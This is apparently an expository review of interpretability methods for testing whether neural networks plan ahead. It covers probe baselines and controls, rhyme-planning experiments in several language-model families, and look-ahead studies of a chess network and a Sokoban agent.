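The most direct way to check for reconstruction is to compare the probe with a baseline that sees only the text. By the inequality, a perfect text-only predictor would always do at least as well as the probe. With greedy decoding, a copy of the language model would be such a predictor. The result therefore depends on how capable the baseline is. Beating word counts is much easier than beating a program that can compare the start and goal layouts.

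If the probe beats a reasonable baseline, the model has probably done some work that makes the later action easier to predict. That work may have been planning or just reading the goal correctly.

Ma and Rui check their couplet results differently. They treat their probes' failure on general text as a negative control, which they take to show that such probes can't find later words in just any hidden state. But a probe that itself worked out the rhyme from the first line would also succeed on couplets and fail on general text.

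Even with a good baseline, subtracting its accuracy from the probe's can hide what the hidden state adds. Suppose a later action is equally likely to be "pick up red", "pick up blue", "put down red" or "put down blue". A text-only predictor identifies only the verb, and a probe on the hidden state identifies only the colour. Each is right half the time, so the difference is zero, even though a predictor given both the text and the hidden state is always right.

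*Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this problem by giving the baseline's information to both predictors:

information added = loss with the baseline alone − loss with the baseline and the hidden state

In the example, the loss falls from one bit to zero, so the hidden state adds one bit. In a related calculation for their household agents, Mehta and Datta removed what the number of actions since the plan could explain, and their probe still explained 57% of the remaining variation. This is good evidence that the hidden states carry information beyond the number of actions, but the baseline didn't include the text of the task.

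The size of a gain also depends on the room for improvement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) defines a floor, set by how much the baseline's information determines about the target, and a ceiling, set by how much the full input determines. It divides the gain from the hidden state by the headroom, which is the distance between the floor and the ceiling. If the floor is 0.5, a rise to 0.6 covers half the headroom when the ceiling is 0.7, but only a fifth when it is 1. Ceilings below 1 are common when a model samples its actions, because the prompt then only partly determines the choice.

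### Puzzles that break the shortcut

A researcher can also test the probe on puzzles where a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer. If all the training puzzles start with three separate blocks, the third action is always to pick up the block that goes on top in the goal. Suppose instead that red starts on top of blue, and the goal is yellow at the bottom, blue in the middle and red on top. The model must first pick up red and put it on the table, so its third action is "pick up blue". A probe that had learned to predict the goal's top block would give "pick up red".

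If the probe gets such puzzles right without further training, that shortcut can't explain its success, though a more general rule might. Failure is less informative, because the model may store its plan differently in the new puzzles.

The test puzzles should at least not be disguised copies of the training puzzles. Sion made 16 variants of each puzzle, for example by renaming places or reordering rules, and kept all 16 together in one data set. Some probes were right 80% to 93% of the time on training puzzles but only 24% to 31% on unseen ones, where guessing would be right about 17% of the time. If Sion had split the variants at random, some of this memorisation might have looked like success.

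### The path not taken

Sion's *Before the Choice*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, shows how several of these problems can arise in one project. It tests whether the hidden states of Gemma-4-31B contain the route the model doesn't choose. Each puzzle describes two routes through a set of named places, with a reward at the end of each. The model answers with the letter of one route, and the probe reads the hidden state just before the answer. The places on the unchosen route never appear in the output, so the probe can't succeed by detecting a place name the model is about to write.

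The probe was first meant to predict the last place on the unchosen route. Before running any probes, Sion checked 300 trial puzzles and found that this place always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A probe could have found it by picking out the smallest number, so Sion changed the target to the second place on the unchosen route.

The probe had to choose among six places. The test used pairs of puzzles that differed in the unchosen route, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both puzzles. Random guessing would get 1/6 × 1/6, or 0.028, of pairs right. Sion fixed the procedure in advance and ran the test once, on 293 pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that traced neither route scored 0.195 using seven simple features of the text and the model's choice.

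The low score turned out to be poor evidence about the model, because the probe couldn't reliably identify even a place that the prompt named directly after the chosen action. The probe compared the hidden state with vectors for the candidate names, taken without their context. Sion therefore replaced these vectors with hidden states from the points where the prompt mentions each place. The new probe got 68.8% of the pairs right in exploratory tests.

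Only two places lie two steps from the start, one on each route, so identifying the one on the chosen route also reveals the other by elimination. A control that used this elimination scored 0.818, higher than the probe that predicted the unchosen place directly. The probe could therefore have succeeded without any separate information about the unchosen route, and more puzzles of the same kind would not have ruled this out.

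One control with as many weights as the probe scored only 0.403, while a linear control scored 0.571. Here too, comparing the probe with the weaker control would have exaggerated its advantage.

### Two puzzles with the same candidates

Sion then redesigned the puzzles to rule out elimination. The unchosen route now splits into two continuations of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In each pair of puzzles, the two continuations swap roles, while the best choice, the chosen route and the names stay the same. The rules that differ come after the mentions of the two candidates that the probe uses. A transformer's hidden states depend only on earlier text, so the candidates' hidden states are identical in the two puzzles.

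A decoder that knows only the model's choice and these candidate states can't score above 0.5. Call the candidates X and Y, and suppose that X is correct in the first puzzle and Y in the second. The decoder receives the same input both times, so it must give the same answer both times. If it answers X, it is right only in the first puzzle, and if it answers Y, only in the second. A decoder that guesses at random, choosing X with probability q and Y with probability 1 − q, does no better on average:

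expected accuracy = (q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 0.5

A true accuracy above 0.5 would therefore require information from the hidden state just before the answer, which is the only other input and can differ between the two puzzles.

The accuracy was 0.521, with a 95% interval of 0.480 to 0.557 and a p-value of 0.18. A probe with no relevant information would do at least this well about 18% of the time, so the result is not clear evidence of a signal.

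Sion first planned to compare the fraction of pairs in which both answers were correct with 0.25, a null hypothesis that assumes the two answers are independent. But a decoder can give opposite answers to the two puzzles in a pair while choosing at random which puzzle gets which answer. It then gets both right in half the pairs and both wrong in the rest. In simulations, such a decoder passed the original test every time. Before recording the hidden states, Sion switched to using accuracy on single puzzles.

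This null result is more informative than the first one because the probe had passed two checks. It identified the first place on the chosen route among twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, and the correct continuation of the chosen route 75.6% of the time. But both checks concern the chosen route, and the model may store the other one in a different form. (Planted signals have a similar limit, since they test only the form that the researcher plants.)

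The result is also compatible with a small effect. If the true accuracy were about 0.52, a new test with 600 groups of puzzles would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting it, so Sion did not run one. More training data might also make the unchosen route readable. Accuracy in identifying the first place on the chosen route rose from 39% with about 218 training puzzles to 75% with 852, and to 88.6% with a larger data set.

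Finally, the test covers one kind of probe and one position in the text. In pairs where the differing rules came before the mentions of the candidates, the probe's accuracy was 0.703, so information about the unchosen route was readable. This doesn't show that the model had followed that route in advance, and neither would a score well above 0.5 in the main test. The full prompts differ, so the hidden state might contain just the changed rule, from which the probe could work out the correct continuation.

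### What each control excludes

All the controls below test whether a later action is genuinely decodable, not whether the model uses the information.

| Control | False explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Control task and selectivity | The probe memorised a label for each input |
| Shuffled labels | Uneven label frequencies produced the score |
| Probes of different capacity | Only a large probe, doing much of the work itself, can succeed |
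| Description length | The probe needed many weights or examples to learn the task |
| Untrained model | Any random mixture of the text would work as well |
| Text-only baseline | The tested predictor could do as well from the text alone |
| Test puzzles with new structure | The probe used a shortcut that works only in the training puzzles |
| Paired puzzles with identical candidates | The probe inferred the unchosen path from the choice and the candidates |

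## Does the model act on the future information that a probe finds?

To test whether a model uses the information a probe can decode, researchers change the model's hidden states while it runs. They can replace a whole hidden state, remove one property from it, or turn individual features up or down. Most of the evidence from language models concerns rhyme, because the first line of a couplet restricts the last word of the second line well before the model writes it.

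### Replacing a hidden state

Activation patching, introduced earlier with the upside-down tower, inserts a hidden state from one prompt into the model's run on another. Nainani and colleagues write the result as a difference:

effect = outcome with the replaced hidden state − outcome without it

The outcome can be any number computed from the model's output, such as the probability of "pick up yellow" as the third action in the three-block puzzle. If that probability rises from 0.05 to 0.80 when the researcher inserts the hidden state from the upside-down tower, the effect is 0.75.

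The meaning of a positive result depends on the choice of prompts. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain this for chess positions in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The new hidden state carries over everything that differs between the two inputs, so if they differ in many ways, any of those differences could have changed the action. A good pair differs in one detail that matters to a planner but that a simpler method could easily miss.

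Inserting a foreign hidden state can also simply disrupt the model, so Ma and Rui ran two controls in their couplet study. They replaced the hidden state with zeros in one and with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather in the other. In both, the model almost never produced the other couplet's rhyme.

If replacing a hidden state doesn't change the model's action, this shows only that the model didn't need the original information in that state. Other hidden states may contain the same information, or the model may retrieve it again from the prompt. In the grid study described earlier, replacing hidden states at a single layer never changed the agent's move, but replacing them at all layers sometimes did.

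### Removing what the probe reads

Instead of replacing the whole hidden state, a researcher can remove only the property that a probe has found. The weights of a linear probe define a direction w, and the researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state h that lies along it:

new hidden state = h − (w·h / w·w) × w

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose a probe adds the two numbers in a hidden state and predicts "red" if the sum is positive and "yellow" if it is negative, so w is (1, 1). For the hidden state (3, 1), w·h is 4 and w·w is 2. The researcher subtracts 4/2 × (1, 1), which leaves (1, −1). This subtraction makes the sum zero for any hidden state, so its sign no longer separates red from yellow. The difference between the two numbers is still 2, so anything the model stores in that difference remains.

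If the model often picks up the wrong third block after this removal, it was relying on something along that direction. That could be the third action itself, or the goal or another property correlated with the action. Removing a random direction as a control shows how much harm any such removal does. If the model performs as well as before, it may have ignored the property, or it may have a second copy in a form the probe doesn't read.

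### Turning features up and down

A feature-level intervention changes the features found by a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. A related tool, the transcoder, is a separate network that learns to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward part using many features, most of which are zero at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, label each feature by the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They can then, for example, set a feature for "accountant" to zero or multiply it by five.

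Suppressing a feature that is already active tests whether the model relies on it. Injecting an inactive feature is a weaker test, because a model could respond to an injected plan without ever forming one itself.

The tools can miss features, so a failure to find a planning feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't plan. Strong interventions can also break the model. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for a minus sign in one programming task, Gemma-2-2B wrote a faulty line followed by stray quotation marks. The minus sign disappeared as predicted, but so did the rest of the working program, and the researchers labelled the case "can't say".

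### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known example of planning in a language model comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that used transcoder features. Given the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words before the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme itself, and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". So the model used possible rhymes to choose the words leading up to them, and didn't just store them until the end of the line. Steering these features changed the last word only when the researchers steered them at the line break.

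They then injected a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model normally wrote about "the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This line doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injected feature overrode the requirement to rhyme.

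The suppression test is better evidence that Claude plans rhymes on its own, because the features it suppresses were already active. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed the features in the other half or the model did not always plan. *What's the plan?* adds that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, so outside researchers can't reproduce it.

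### Readable at the line break, used elsewhere

Ma and Rui looked for the same kind of plan in 14 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary text, their probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, until they did no better than the word-frequency baseline. In couplets, probes on the hidden state at the line break predicted the closing word better than probes on the hidden states at the first words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme.

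This advantage of the line break grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. It was also clearly above zero in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but not in most of the smaller ones.

Ma and Rui then tested use with five pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ended in "fright" or "fear", and the second line always began "and hoped that". When they inserted the hidden state for "fear" into the "fright" prompt, one completion was "and hoped that someone would appear". They drew 20 completions per pair. When they replaced the hidden states at every layer of one position, these shares of completions switched to the other rhyme:

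| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large and showed almost no effect. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, changes at the last word worked in the early layers and largely stopped working around layer 30. Changes at the line break began to work at about the same point and peaked at layer 33, with a success rate of 63% (40% to 90% across the five pairs). Ma and Rui call this a handoff of the rhyme from one position to the other, and the shift is clear despite the variation between pairs. In a separate experiment with far more prompts, steering at the line break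 produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions across layers 30 to 40.

They also traced how the rhyme reached the line break. Each attention layer contains several heads, which read from earlier positions separately. In Gemma-3-27B, three heads at the line break gave at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the first line. Replacing the outputs of up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five switched the rhyme in 46% of completions. In a stricter version, Ma and Rui changed only what those five heads had read from the last word. This switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

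Ma and Rui suggest that in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the line break may have accumulated information by attending to the rhyme word, without any later computation using that information. Their null result is stronger evidence than one from a single layer because they also replaced all layers at once. But they left the last word of the first line intact, so the model could have used that word instead.

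*What's the plan?* found such a backup in Gemma-3-27B by preventing later positions from attending to the last word, the line break or both. The model still rhymed well when only one was blocked, but it rhymed badly when both were. The same test on the Qwen and Llama models would help show whether the information at their line breaks is a backup or has no function.

### Looking ahead or looking back

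A model can rhyme without planning. It can write most of the second line and retrieve the word it has to rhyme with only when the line is about to end. Replacing the hidden state at "fright", the last word of the first line, with one from "fear" would change the rhyme in this case too, because the model would retrieve "fear" instead. A successful intervention there is therefore poor evidence that the model chose the rhyme early.

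Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts, and *What's the plan?* does the same. In forward planning, an earlier hidden state contains information that causes the model to write a particular word later. In backward planning, that information also shapes the words leading up to that word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already have a feature for "Austin" at the word "Texas", and may need it to write "Austin" later. But it can write "is" without knowing the capital, so this would be forward planning only.

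*What's the plan?* tests backward planning with ten rhyme families, such as words ending in *-ight*. For each family, the researchers computed steering directions from average hidden states, as in the tool-call study, using 85 first lines and keeping 20 for testing. They added each direction at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the normal one had without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. This agrees with the result of Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma-2-9B.

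Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards *-ight* it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure such changes, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Only the remaining words of the second line could then suggest the rhyme. For lines written without steering, every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. For lines written with steering, the preference for the new rhyme family was about as strong.

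The result shows that the second line fits its rhyme, but not how early the model began to fit it. The fit could come entirely from the last two or three words. For instance, "Bathed in a golden" strongly suggests "light". Two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B transmit much of the rhyme information. Both attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the next token only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line.

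To test how specific the plan is, the researchers also steered the models towards either "light" or "night" in a line where both rhyme. This changed the probability of the target word by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. The Gemma models seem to plan a sound more than a particular word, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for particular words.

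### What happens in Qwen

Hanna and Ameisen found evidence that Qwen3 looks back at the first line of a couplet to find a rhyme for the second. They gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. The larger models did little to prepare the rhyme in advance. When the second line was nearly finished, features for "near the end of a line" became active and led the model to attend to the end of the first line, where it found the rhyme. This explains why Ma and Rui could change the rhyme in Qwen3 at the last word but not at the line break.

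To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words they wrote under steering did not prepare for the new rhyme any better than the words they had written without it. With the steering still on, the models reached the new rhyme about equally often whichever of the two sets of words they continued from. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning.

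This appears to contradict *What's the plan?*, which reports backward planning in every model it tested, including models from the Qwen3 family, but the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so the model could look up the new rhyme directly, and any help from the words in between might not have shown. *What's the plan?* removed the first line, which makes its test more sensitive to weak hints. A model that looks up its rhyme late and adapts only the last few words could pass that test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

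Hanna and Ameisen found some support for this middle position. In a minority of Qwen3-14B's couplets, a feature for the closing word was active slightly before that word, often in short phrases such as "in the night". When they added such features while the models continued simple stories, the models often wrote the target word, and the larger ones sometimes adapted the phrase around it. However, few outputs were coherent and also contained the word in a context adapted to it.

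### Planning one word ahead

Larger models did better when they had to plan only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. The two smallest models always predicted "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that required it.

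The researchers then intervened on features for the expected noun, such as "accountant". Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Where the model had wrongly favoured "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that required "a". The models mostly say "a" by default, so they may need the plan only when the planned noun calls for "an".

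The intervention also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, even though they often failed the task. Far fewer planning features were active when these models got a sentence wrong than when they got one right. The models seem to have the planning mechanism but don't reliably activate it. This fits a result from a related task, where smaller models correctly calculated that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

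*What's the plan?* includes a small version of this task with Gemma-3-27B. One question was how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost. Steering at the question mark changed "are" to "is" in 93% of the model's answers to this question and the number to "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed more than the verb, which supports the idea that one stored answer influenced both words.

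The average results are much weaker. Across the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. If the question about the keys was one of the ten test questions, it alone accounts for almost all of the effect on the verb. On questions with the answer 1, steering changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number, as one would expect if it acted only on the verb.

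### One model, two strategies

Nainani and colleagues applied stricter criteria to Gemma-2-2B. They count a feature as planning for a later token if that token is among the ones the feature most promotes, and if suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the later token disappear. They call it improvisation if the feature promotes the later token but matters only immediately before the model writes it.

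They examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved. Their method found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and assigned neither label to the other 36. They saw no clear rule for when the model planned and when it improvised, and it could switch from one token to the next within the same program.

The plans often covered short distances. In one task, the model had to write a program that arranged digits into the largest possible number. It began the program with "digits" because it was about to sort them. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "sort", the model began with "max_num" instead and produced a program that failed. In the sorting task described earlier, the planned "1" came eight tokens after the comma it influenced.

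The base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, all six would have fallen among the planning tasks only about 1% of the time. But planning tasks may be harder, so the comparison doesn't show that a lack of planning caused the failures. The base model sometimes planned for the wrong token. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, its features promoted both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign led the model to the correct formula, so it had been using a plan, and a competing plan was close enough in strength to replace it.

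### Where the rhyme studies disagree

*What's the plan?* calls implicit planning universal, while Nainani and colleagues conclude that it is not. Their tests measured different things:

| Study | Models | Could researchers change the rhyme early? | Did the rhyme shape the words before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku study | One | Yes, in 70% of cases with an injected word | Yes, in the examples examined |
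| *What's the plan?* | 23, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | Yes, at the last word in all models and at the line break in two sizes of Gemma | Yes, more than chance in all models |
| Ma and Rui | 14, from 0.6 to 70 billion | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5, from 0.6 to 14 billion | Yes, in about 40% of cases in the larger models | Little sign of it |
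| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | No early planning feature found | No |

The word "universal" is justified if planning includes any influence of the rhyme on the words before it, but too strong if planning means choosing a word before the line begins. Among the open models, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B come closest to choosing a word that early, though the evidence is stronger that they choose the rhyme's sound than the word itself. The finding that Gemma-2-2B improvises is narrow, because the detailed analysis covers a single couplet and depends on which features the tool had learned.

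None of these experiments shows that a rhyme is settled at the line break. Testing that would require sampling repeatedly from the line break without any intervention. The experiments also don't show whether a stored rhyme is a case of pre-caching.

### A chess network that uses a later move

Outside language models, researchers have combined decoding and intervention more convincingly. Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The full program searches through possible moves, but they used only the network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes tokens.

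The experiment used 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not. Each puzzle had one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. If white moves a knight, black captures it and white gives checkmate with a rook, the rook move is the third. The experiment tested whether Leela uses the third move when choosing the first.

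For every puzzle, they made a second position by changing one detail, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, to exclude details that a simple rule of thumb would pick up. Then they replaced the hidden state of one square at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the best move:

log odds = log [p / (1 − p)]

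At layer 10, replacing the hidden state of the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move ends, replacing the hidden state of the most sensitive one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

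Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When they zeroed the one attention weight that connects these two squares, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing all 4,095 other weights in that head had a much smaller effect. A separate probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

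These results show that the network computes a later move and uses it to choose the current move. They don't show how often it does so in normal play, because the selection left only 2.5% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker where the first two moves ended on different squares. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this depends strongly on the position.

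A look-ahead computation may also influence the move without determining it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead had failed there or had been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences for certain moves, override look-ahead.

### A plan made of arrows

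Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban forms a plan that they could read and change. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error and had no built-in model of the game. Its network keeps a separate list of numbers for every square and updates these lists three times before each move.

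For each square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, or that it would never do so. Other probes predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off the square. Each probe had only 160 weights and read the numbers for one square. The researchers compared these probes with others that read the raw picture of the board, and the probes on the network did far better. (The raw-picture probes saw at most nine squares, so they were a weaker baseline than one that sees the whole board.)

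When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could also see the plan change before the agent moved. In one example, the agent planned a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. By changing the numbers that encode the arrows, the researchers could steer the agent to form and carry out the plan they wanted.

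### Why board games are easier to test

In both games, the researchers could guess where to look for a plan, because a move involves particular squares and both networks process each square separately. A couplet has no such obvious place for the rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the rhyme at the line break, while Qwen3 retrieves it from the previous word, so a researcher who tests only one position can easily miss a plan.

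Games also provide clear answers and as many test cases as a researcher wants. A chess program can compute the best sequence of moves, and moving one piece creates a closely matched second position. Jenner and colleagues could therefore average over thousands of puzzles, whereas Ma and Rui had five pairs of prompts. Changing the required rhyme of a line of verse without changing its meaning is also much harder than moving a chess piece.

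The most important difference is that a good first move in these puzzles depends on the later moves, so if the network looks ahead, the effect should appear in its next output. In a couplet, most of the second line can be the same whatever the rhyme, and the model can look up the rhyme again when it needs it.

The chess test doesn't show whether a plan lasts from one move to the next. Leela has no memory of what it computed for earlier positions, so it has to find the third move again when it is time to play it. The Sokoban agent carries its activations over from one move to the next, as a language model can do through attention, so it can keep a plan and follow it, or change it along the way.
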